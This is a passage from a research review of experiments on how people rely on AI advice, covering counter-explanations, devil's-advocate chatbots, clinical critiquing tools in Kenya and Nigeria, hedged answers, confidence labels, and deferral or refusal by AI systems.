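- Total inappropriate reliance fell by 19% to 36%.
- The accuracy of final decisions rose by 8% to 20%.

Srinivasan and Thomason's headline result, a reduction of "up to 38%" in inappropriate reliance, comes from a separate test, in which the AI gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low.

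Total inappropriate reliance is the rate of accepting wrong advice (overreliance) plus the rate of rejecting right advice. It equals 1 minus discernment, so discernment rises when the total falls. In at least some of the tasks, the total fell by a larger percentage than overreliance did, so people must also have rejected right advice less often. If contradiction had only made the AI less credible, they would have rejected right advice more often.

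This is the best evidence in this group of experiments that an objection can improve judgment, but the improvement may have come from the information in the objection rather than from the contradiction itself. GPT-4o wrote the counter-explanations and could presumably answer most school science questions, so it may have given better reasons against wrong answers than against right ones. If so, contradiction again came with new evidence about the correct answer.

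Slowing people down may explain part of the effect. In another experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason made trusting users wait ten seconds before giving their final answer, without showing them any counter-argument. This also reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy.

Another problem is that the significant results come only from moments of high trust. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but counter-explanations could have changed who still trusted the AI later, and on which problems. Users who still rated their trust in the AI above 8 after it had questioned its own answers may have differed from those who rated it that highly without seeing it do so. The improvements were smaller across all the problems on which users and the AI initially disagreed, and Srinivasan and Thomason did not test them for significance.

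Showing counter-explanations on every problem helped less than showing them only when the user's trust was high. With the overconfident AI, people who always saw them did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason think users examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear. This suggests that timing matters, but the timing depended on the user's trust, not on whether the advice was wrong. A user who worked out the rule would have learned only that their last trust rating was high.

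A final test used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old by current standards. Thirty people saw reasons for the model's answer when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high, while another 30 saw neither. When trust was low or high, total inappropriate reliance was 68% with the explanations and 84% without, so discernment was about 32 points instead of 17. When trust was high, people accepted 42% of wrong advice with the explanations and 56% without.

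In this test, the model answered each question ten times and could offer a counter-explanation only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer. Counter-explanations therefore tended to appear when the model was less sure, which gave users a reason to take them seriously. The test doesn't show how much this contributed to the results, because the main figures combine reasons for the advice with reasons against it.

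Participants in all these tests learned the correct answer after every problem, which chatbot users rarely do. The AI also needed a measure of how much participants trusted it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate this from people's earlier interactions instead of asking them, but their methods were poor at detecting very low or very high trust.

### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against a view whatever its merits, so the mere fact that it objects carries no information. It can help only through the quality of its arguments or by making people think again. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, compared an AI in this role with two others. Their 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, first alone and then with the AI's help:

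- The recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The analyst showed evidence for and against all three categories and marked two as plausible, without choosing between them.
- The devil's advocate showed only evidence against the participant's first answer and suggested an alternative, even when the AI's own prediction matched that answer.

Each role had a 90% accurate version and a 65% accurate version, and participants knew the accuracy of the version they were using. People working alone were correct about 80% of the time.

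Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance at both levels of accuracy. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. They defined overreliance as the share of final answers that were wrong when the AI was wrong, and underreliance as the share that were wrong when the AI was right. The 90% accurate AI was right on 18 items and wrong on two, so

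mistakes = 18 × underreliance + 2 × overreliance.

With an AI that is right on 18 of 20 items (90%), a ten-point rise in underreliance (rejecting right advice) adds 1.8 mistakes, while a ten-point fall in overreliance (accepting wrong advice) prevents only 0.2. With an AI that is right on 13 items (65%), the same changes add 1.3 mistakes and prevent 0.7. To prevent as many mistakes as it adds, a devil's advocate has to cut overreliance by nine points for every point of underreliance it adds with the more accurate AI, and by just under two points with the less accurate one.

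The results broadly fit this calculation. When the AI was 90% accurate, people who used the recommender made significantly fewer mistakes than those who used either of the other roles. When the AI was 65% accurate, the analyst did best, though its advantage was significant only over the devil's advocate. The analyst reduced overreliance too, without opposing anyone's answer. At both levels of accuracy, participants were reluctant to use the devil's advocate again.

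The overreliance figures for the more accurate AI are uncertain because they depend on just two news items per person. The devil's advocate also never told people what the AI had predicted, so a wrong answer didn't mean that someone had accepted wrong advice, especially as there were two wrong categories to choose from. The experiment gives clearer evidence of how constant objections affect people's mistakes than of how they affect reliance.

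Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on groups in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They had 350 people, mostly in groups of three, predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each person made a prediction and saw one from an AI model, and then the group discussed the case. In most of the 120 groups, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than today's, acted as a devil's advocate. It opposed either the AI model's prediction or the group's initial majority view. Some versions spoke only at the start, while others replied to people's arguments throughout.

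Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that kept arguing against the AI's prediction significantly improved groups' accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations over groups without a devil's advocate (p = 0.047). With four versions to compare, a result this close to the 0.05 cut-off could well be chance. None of the versions significantly changed how often groups followed wrong predictions. The version that argued against the AI only at the start may have led groups to follow more of the AI's right predictions (p = 0.062). Perhaps its questions made them examine cases more carefully and see that the AI was right, but the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion.

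The AI's predictions were worst for Black defendants with few previous offences, because Chiang and colleagues had left such people out of its training data. In the group task, it was right about only 37.5% of these defendants. A devil's advocate that opposed the AI should have helped most in these cases, but it did not reliably reduce how often groups accepted the AI's mistakes. It had access to the AI's predictions but not to information about the gap in the training data, so it could not identify the cases where its objections mattered most.

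People were poor judges of how well their group had done. Those in the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, and they thought less of the information their teammates had provided than people in groups without a devil's advocate did. By contrast, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI counterarguments raised people's satisfaction with their group's decisions from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, though these decisions, such as whom to promote, had no right answer to check them against. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment with 96 people, again found that such counterarguments improved satisfaction.

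In Chiang and colleagues' study, the versions that opposed the group's majority had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. These versions are the closest to an AI that tells users they are wrong. One explanation they offer comes from research on human groups, including Nemeth and colleagues (2001), which suggests that a devil's advocate is less effective than someone who sincerely disagrees. People who are only playing the part may struggle to make a creative and persuasive case.

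Authentic dissent is also evidence in itself, even when the dissenter argues badly. A devil's advocate's objection is not evidence in itself, and Chiang and colleagues told participants that the chatbot was a devil's advocate. An AI's disagreement counts as authentic in this sense if its objections depend on an independent assessment of the question, whether or not the AI holds beliefs the way a person does.

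None of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of AI dissent. A simple test would show all participants the same objections to the same answers. Half would be told that the AI objects only when its own answer differs, and half would be told that it objects to everything. If the first group changed more of their wrong answers without giving up more of their right ones, they would be using the fact that the AI disagreed as evidence.

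## Warnings and critiquing systems that speak up when they find an error

Smoke alarms, cockpit warning lights and programs that check prescriptions give a warning only when they detect a fault, whereas a devil's advocate objects whatever the user has done. Users of these systems have to decide whether to act when there is a warning and whether to relax when there isn't. Engineers studied these two decisions separately long before chatbots existed. Two recent trials gave clinicians a language model that checks their work.

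### Programs that critique a plan

Early medical software usually tried to make the diagnosis or choose the treatment itself. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) described ATTENDING, a program that instead took a doctor's plan for anaesthetising a patient and discussed its risks and the trade-offs between them. Miller thought this had social and legal advantages, because a program that produced its own plan would in effect be telling doctors how to practise medicine. According to a grant summary on Grantome, later versions critiqued doctors' plans for patients on ventilators and patients with high blood pressure.

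Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, distinguishes critiquing systems from ordinary expert systems, which take a description of a problem and return a solution. A critiquing system, or critic, also takes the user's own solution and returns comments on it. Some critics work out their own solution and report where the user's differs, while others only check the user's solution for particular faults.

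A critiquing system can detect faults in a plan without being able to solve the whole problem. For example, it can warn that two drugs are dangerous together without being able to work out which drug would cure the patient. But the absence of a warning means only that the system found none of the faults it can detect. A user who takes it as approval of the whole plan will be overconfident about the parts the system can't check.

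A system that stays quiet until it finds an error also spares users advice they don't need. In an early pilot of a decision aid for trauma teams, physicians disliked having the aid's entire management plan constantly on display. Irandoust adds that people may tolerate criticism from a computer better than from a colleague because the computer's criticism stays private. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed gave a similar reason for taking their questions to AI.

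Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, ran a controlled test of a critiquing program in blood banking, where technologists have to identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could attack donated red cells. Over four cases, technologists who had the program misdiagnosed significantly less often than those who had no decision support (p < 0.000005).

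This result is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the critic supplied expert knowledge as well as objections, and a program that just displayed the right answer might have helped as much. An error rate pooled over four cases also can't show how technologists responded to false objections, or whether they became less careful when the program gave no warning about a mistake it couldn't detect.

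### Acting on warnings and relying on silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to do nothing as long as there is no alert. Since "reliance" on AI usually means following advice of any kind, "acting on warnings" and "relying on silence" are clearer terms.

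Ideally, people would rely on a system's warnings and its silence according to how often each is right. Both rates depend on how often the user makes mistakes, as does the value of an AI's agreement.

Suppose a user makes errors in 5% of cases, and the system flags 90% of the errors but also 10% of the correct work. Out of 1,000 cases, it flags 45 of the 50 errors and 95 of the 950 correct cases. Only 45 of its 140 warnings (32%) are right, although it judges 90% of all cases correctly. The absence of a warning is much more reliable, since 855 of the 860 unflagged cases (99.4%) are correct.

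If accepting a false objection turns a right answer into a wrong one, a user who accepted every objection would fix 45 errors and create 95, leaving 900 correct cases, compared with 950 if they had ignored the system. To benefit from the system, a user would have to accept correct objections at more than 2.1 times (95/45) the rate at which they accept false ones.

A user who can recheck the flagged cases does much better. If they rechecked all 140 and always reached the right answer, only five errors would remain, and they would not have to recheck the other 860 cases. An objection that is probably wrong can still be worth having if it is easy to check.

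The share of objections that are right also depends on how often the user makes mistakes. If a beginner makes errors in 30% of cases, the same system objects correctly 270 times and falsely 70 times, so 79% of its objections are right. A beginner should therefore take the system's objections more seriously than an expert should.

### What a greater willingness to object does

A designer can make a system object more often by lowering the threshold of evidence it needs to speak up. The table shows how the example system's results change with this threshold if its ability to tell errors from correct work stays the same (a d′ of about 2.56).

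| Per 1,000 cases, 50 with errors | Rarely objects | As in the example | Objects readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 45 | 49 |
| Correct cases flagged | 10 | 95 | 290 |
| Objections that are right | 75% | 32% | 14% |
| Silences that are right | 97.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

When a system objects more readily, each objection is weaker evidence of an error, and its silence is stronger evidence that there is none. Its users should doubt most of its warnings but feel safer when it gives none, so there is no single answer to whether they should believe it more or less.

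The two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues use count only disagreements, so they would miss the change in how much users can infer from the system's silence. A user who learned to stop rechecking work the system had not flagged would be relying on it more appropriately, but neither ratio would change.

### False alarms and misses

People adjust to the quality of a warning system, but not fully. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator, which for some of them carried no information. They partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings but kept responding to useless ones throughout the experiment. Useless warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging. Mishra and colleagues' participants similarly treated agreement as confirmation even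 when it meant nothing.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that false alarms made people less inclined to act on warnings and to rely on silence, whereas misses reduced only their reliance on silence.

Other experiments found a different pattern. In one, which tested aids that were right between 55% and 100% of the time, false alarms mainly made people less likely to act on warnings, and misses mainly made them less likely to rely on the aid when it was silent, but each also had a smaller effect on the other response. Two experiments with simulated drones found that the two responses were relatively independent. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked where pilots looked while using an aid that was either perfect or 60% reliable, and the results were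 consistent with two distinct responses.

Across the experiments, false alarms mostly make users less willing to act on warnings, and misses mostly make them less willing to rely on silence. People therefore seem to learn something more specific than how credible a system is overall, which counts against the strongest version of the credibility view. But false alarms also reduce users' reliance on silence, which fits the credibility view. If the false alarms come from a lower threshold, as in the table, this happens just as silence becomes more dependable, because the system misses fewer errors.

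In the two drone experiments, false alarms from unreliable aids were also associated with poorer responses to system failures. Misses were associated with poorer performance on the pilots' other tasks, likely because someone who can't rely on an aid's silence has to keep watching the gauges. Operators can also rely on silence too much. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, give operators who fail to react as an example of the harm that overreliance on automation can do.

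### An AI that checks clinicians' notes in Kenya

WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that a Kenyan clinician named Njeri said she would have sent a child home if an AI tool had not alerted her to a possible heart problem. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o. It reads clinicians' notes as they type and shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one.

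*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) studied an almost identical version in about 40,000 visits to the same network of clinics and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al.) followed with a randomised trial that assigned 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool, and analysed 9,347 patients' visits.

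Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.55 to 1.08). A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a modest one is possible.

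A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and clinicians' responses to them. The panel considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

These figures imply that many clinicians were wrong to override the alerts. They departed from the advice at least partly in 805 cases, and the panel found 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. At least 521 of the 805 departures (65%) were therefore unjustified, even if all 195 cases of full adherence were too.

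In the base-rate example, users had good reason to ignore most objections. Here the advice was usually sound, so bad advice can't explain most of the overrides. But an alert can give sound advice even when the clinician hasn't made a mistake. A red alert might recommend a sensible extra test when the clinician's plan was already adequate, and the panel could have rated that advice appropriate. The share of alerts that identified a real mistake may therefore be lower than 92%.

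The panel judged only 42 of the 1,000 alerts unsafe or inappropriate. The trial therefore gives good evidence of underreliance but little evidence about whether clinicians reject bad objections. To measure how well clinicians tell good objections from bad ones, researchers need a system that is often wrong.

### Whether health workers separated good objections from bad

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study in which 21 community health workers examined 660 patients at two clinics in Nigeria. For each patient, the health worker wrote a complete care plan, read a language model's comments on it and then revised it. A physician examined the same patient separately and made a new plan. The health workers' plans were never used for treatment.

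The model recommended 3.8 changes per patient, although it was instructed to be concise. To see whether these changes were helpful, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each one would move the plan closer to the physician's or further from it. About 53% would have moved it closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction.

Health workers followed 37% of the helpful recommendations and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so their discernment was only about four percentage points. The table breaks this down by type of recommendation, using Abaluck and colleagues' average numbers per patient.

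| Type of recommendation | Helpful ones followed | Unhelpful ones followed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% | 17 points |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% | 3 points |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% | 22 points |
| Symptoms and examination findings | 24% | 23% | 1 point |
| All | 37% | 34% | 4 points |

Health workers judged recommendations about prescriptions and advice noticeably better than the overall figure suggests. Many of the helpful recommendations were about recording symptoms and findings, a type that health workers seldom acted on, and this lowered the overall rate at which they acted on helpful ones. If the helpful recommendations had been spread over the four types in the same proportions as the unhelpful ones, discernment would have been about ten points.

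Health workers' discernment was too low for the AI's recommendations on laboratory tests to be useful. Unhelpful recommendations outnumbered helpful ones (0.49 against 0.37 per patient), so health workers had to follow the helpful ones at least 1.3 times as often to benefit overall. They followed them only 1.07 times as often. The physicians' own ratings, which didn't depend on GPT-5, are consistent with this. The number of tests they considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients after the AI's comments. Of the 27 anaemia tests that health workers added, one came back positive.

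A user can also respond badly to a good objection. In one case, the model advised confirming a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug. The patient happened to have malaria, so the drug would have been right.

Health workers thought highly of the model even though they were poor at telling its good advice from its bad. They said it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported an error in only 0.5%, perhaps partly because each report required a written explanation. In a final survey, 17 of 19 said they trusted its advice.

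In the study by Abaluck and colleagues, academic doctors who read the notes of 59 patients judged the revised plans clearly better, but the physicians who had examined those patients saw no significant improvement. The Kenyan panel also rated notes more highly when clinicians had the AI. Clinicians there could copy its suggestions into their notes, so better notes may not always have meant better decisions.

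The discernment figures may be too low. The physician's plan was not always the best one, and GPT-5 may have misclassified some recommendations. Such errors would usually make discernment look lower than it was. Health workers may also have checked the comments less carefully than usual because no patient's treatment depended on the plans. Even so, they had professional training, a plan of their own and explicit instructions to adopt only advice they agreed with. If they found it hard to sort good objections from bad, ordinary chatbot users probably will too, at least in subjects they know less well.

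### From warnings to conversation

Unlike a warning light, a chatbot responds to every message, and a reply without an objection can mean that the chatbot looked for mistakes and found none, never looked, or went along with a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve the wording of a business plan may take the lack of criticism as approval of the plan itself. AI Consult's green light avoids some of this confusion because it appears only after a check. A chatbot could tell users which claims it had checked, but they would still have to trust that the check was good.

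Users of a warning system can learn how it behaves because the same alarm monitors the same kind of fault every day. A chatbot may object too readily on legal questions and too rarely on medical ones, and its behavior can change with the user's wording or when the developer updates the model. Experience with its objections in one subject may therefore not help users judge its objections in another. Chatbots give reasons, which an alarm usually can't, but the Nigerian health workers also received written comments and still followed unhelpful recommendations at almost the same rate as helpful ones.

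Unlike a smoke alarm, which samples the air directly, a chatbot also depends on what its user chooses to mention, and may get only one side of a quarrel. The Nigerian model was similarly limited to what the health worker had written down. When Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's observations with the physician's, the model's recommendations about laboratory tests improved significantly. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's, so incomplete information explains only part of its mistakes.

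## Answers that express doubt and refusals to answer

An AI can hedge without knowing what the user thinks. In one large experiment, hedging led people to accept fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. Other ways of showing doubt have worked less well. An AI that declines to answer can change people's decisions in ways its designers did not intend.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It hedges on 12 of its 20 wrong answers and on 8 of its 80 right ones. A user who accepts every unhedged answer and rejects every hedged one will accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, for a discernment of 50 points. This user needs no knowledge of the subject because the AI hedges more often when it is wrong. If the AI placed the same 20 hedges at random, about 16 would fall on right answers and 4 on wrong ones. The same user would then accept about 80% of each,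 for a discernment of about zero.

On this account, an AI's expressed doubt helps users only to the extent that it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Most of the evidence fits this account, but two experiments found benefits from signals that were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

### Hedging in words

People rely more on answers that sound more certain. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's".

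*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedging by an AI improves people's decisions. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, four of which were wrong. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

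First-person hedging reduced users' agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedging had smaller, non-significant effects. The table shows results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.

| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedging | 89% | 67% | 22 points |
| AI with impersonal hedging | 89% | 60% | 29 points |
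| AI with first-person hedging | 90% | 52% | 38 points |
| No AI | 78% | 35% | 43 points |

When the AI hedged in the first person, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) rose from about 0.8 to 1.2. A loss of credibility alone would not produce this increase, but this analysis was exploratory. People without AI were still slightly more accurate (74.2%) than those who saw the hedged answers, because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

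The improvement is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered agreement with right answers from about 93% to 89% and with wrong answers from 56% to 48%, but d′ was about 1.3 with or without a hedge. A hedge therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to accept an answer without helping them tell whether it was right. The improvement came from how the group handled all the answers, including those without a hedge.

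An AI that often sounded unsure may have made people check more. They reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They also searched more often than the group whose AI did not hedge, but that difference was not significant.

First-person hedging also made people less willing to use the AI again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25), although they considered it about as trustworthy as before. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal". A developer who wanted to keep users would therefore have a reason to make the AI hedge only where hedging was useful.

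Hedges may help more when they match the AI's confidence. In one experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), 81 people read explanations that a language model had rewritten to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, according to its confidence in the answer. Their confidence was better calibrated than that of people in earlier experiments who had read the original wording, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment did not measure whether people acted on the answers.

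### Confidence scores

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right on ten puzzles and came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. The label was calibrated on eight puzzles, with high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. It was miscalibrated on seven, where the reverse was true, and medium on the other five. People's accuracy rose by 20 points on the calibrated puzzles after they saw the advice, but by only two on the miscalibrated ones.

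Bad calibration made people worse at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The published odds imply that people gave up a correct answer after wrong advice about a third of the time when the advice was miscalibrated, compared with about one time in eight when it was well calibrated. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they stuck with their first answer more than four times in five when the advice was miscalibrated, and a little over a third of the time when it was well calibrated.

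Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed when the AI's confidence did not match the accuracy of its advice. A simpler explanation is that they followed the confidence labels. In the miscalibrated set, all the right advice was labelled low-confidence and all the wrong advice high-confidence, so someone who always trusted confident advice would do well on the calibrated set and badly on the miscalibrated one. People also rated highly confident advice as much more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), whereas calibration made little difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

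The result is good evidence that confidence labels can mislead people as easily as they help them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two sets contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order. Systematically backwards labels are also worse than ordinary overconfidence. An AI that claims to be 95% sure when it should be 75% sure, and 80% sure when it should be 50% sure, is overconfident, but it still gives the higher score to the answer that is more likely to be right.

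Showing people a real model's uncertainty did not improve their accuracy in Villavicencio, Pan and Wang's *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). They gave 192 people answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to eight hard medical questions, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, and others saw uncertain words highlighted. Accuracy was 66% without any of these and between 62% and 65% with them, and the differences were not significant.

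Highlighting words raised people's agreement with the AI's right answers from 83% to 89% and with its wrong answers from 52% to 57%, so it made the AI more persuasive but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing a score for each step reduced how often people opened a link to check, from 56% of questions to 32%. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the model's scores were overconfident, but they did not measure how well the scores tracked its errors. The displays may also have been hard to use, or the questions too difficult for people to benefit.

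### Disclaimers, highlighting and implicit answers

The 400-person experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. The first was a disclaimer at the end of every answer, with an instruction to verify it. The second was highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The third was an implicit answer, which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion. Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

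| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice (p = 0.04). Every answer had the same disclaimer, so, like the random hedges, it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It may have helped by making people read the reasoning more carefully. But it was the only significant result among 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

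The other two methods significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice on the logic questions. They also seemed to reduce acceptance of right advice, though not significantly. On the jar task, they more clearly reduced the use of helpful advice. The implicit answer cut the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%, and towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. People had to do a calculation to work out the AI's recommendation, and many apparently didn't do it. Highlighting cut the share who almost completely adopted helpful advice from 47% to 30%. The share for unhelpful advice fell less, from 32% to 23%, so highlighting may have made people less discerning.

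### Sources and inconsistencies

An answer can also contain clues to its reliability other than expressed doubt. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people right and wrong answers to difficult questions, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. When answers had neither, participants agreed with 67% of the right ones and 78% of the wrong ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong.

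Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, to 78% and 83%. Links alone raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong answers to 68%. The links mostly led to accurate material, so people could use them to check the AI, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who opened links may already have been more careful.

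Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The inconsistencies arose naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

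Only wrong explanations contained inconsistencies in this experiment, yet most people still accepted the answers that came with them. A signal that tracks error is therefore of little use if people overlook it or don't know how to interpret it. Kim, Liao and colleagues' results with random hedges suggest that even a signal unrelated to error can help if it makes people check.

Researchers could test whether hedges help by prompting people to check answers or by indicating which answers are likely to be wrong. They could give everyone the same number of hedges, placed mostly on wrong answers for some people and at random for others, and let only half of each group look things up. If random hedges helped only people who could look things up, checking would explain the benefit. If hedges placed mostly on wrong answers also helped people who couldn't, those people would be learning from the hedges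 which answers to doubt.

### Answering only when confident

Under selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence is high enough and hands the other cases to a person. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built one to sort wildlife photographs by whether they contained an animal. A model gave each photo a score m from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal), and the system deferred to a person whenever

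θ₁ ≤ m ≤ θ₂.

The model is more confident when a score falls outside this range. The researchers chose the two thresholds to maximise the combined accuracy of the person and the model while limiting how many photos people had to review. In a test on about 150,000 photos, the system passed just under 1% to people. The model was right on 97.8% of the photos it classified itself and would have been right on only 57.7% of those it passed on.

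Selective prediction can reduce overreliance without improving the user's judgment. If the AI in the opening example declined to give the 20 answers it would have hedged, 72 of its remaining 80 answers (90%) would be right. Users could reasonably accept these more readily. They would see only eight wrong answers instead of 20, but the AI would be confident about those eight, so they might be the hardest to catch.

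People can judge the cases an AI returns to them differently than they would without an AI, though designers often assume they don't. To test this assumption, Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people to judge 80 of the photos on which the system had deferred. People were right 61.9% of the time when a message told them that the AI had deferred but did not show its guess, and 58.4% of the time when there was no message. The message may have made them concentrate harder because they expected a difficult photo. Showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy. On photos the AI had misjudged, people were right 42% of the time when they saw only its guess and about 51% of the time otherwise.

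Deferral had a worse effect on doctors and other clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. An AI estimated the likelihood of each condition. One group saw a message that the AI "defers to you" in place of all its wrong predictions and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions on which the AI would have deferred.

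| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments that wrong predictions caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took it that way anyway, just as users of a warning system may take silence to mean that all is well. They also suggest that the predictions still on display drew clinicians' attention to other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had. However, the experienced group also included more physicians,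 and the researchers did not test the difference between the two increases for significance.

Neither experiment shows whether abstaining makes people accept an AI's remaining answers too readily. Bondi and colleagues showed participants only photos that the AI had deferred to a human. Jabbour and colleagues' AI withheld every wrong prediction, so accepting the ones it showed could not be overreliance.

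The hedging experiment comes closer, because people might have taken the absence of a hedge as a guarantee. People who never saw a hedge agreed with 67% of the wrong answers. When other answers had hedges, people agreed with 67% of the unhedged wrong answers if those hedges were impersonal and 56% if they were in the first person. These exploratory results give no sign that hedging some answers made people too trusting of the rest. But a refusal is more conspicuous than a hedge and could have a different effect.

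### Refusals in conversation

A chatbot may decline a question because it can't answer reliably or because its developer doesn't want it to answer. Only the first kind of refusal is evidence about how reliably it can answer. A chatbot that won't recommend a dose of a drug may be capable of giving the correct standard dose. If users think it refused because it couldn't answer reliably, they may reject its good answers to other medical questions. They may also wrongly assume that if a chatbot refuses often, the answers it does give are likely to be right.

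Users can't always tell whether an AI is expressing doubt or refusing to answer. When Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 186 people why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 102 thought it was unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or was restricted in giving medical advice. A chatbot could reduce the confusion by stating its reason for refusing. The wildlife and medical experiments can't show whether this would work, because their systems deferred only for reasons of reliability and users couldn't rephrase the question or argue.

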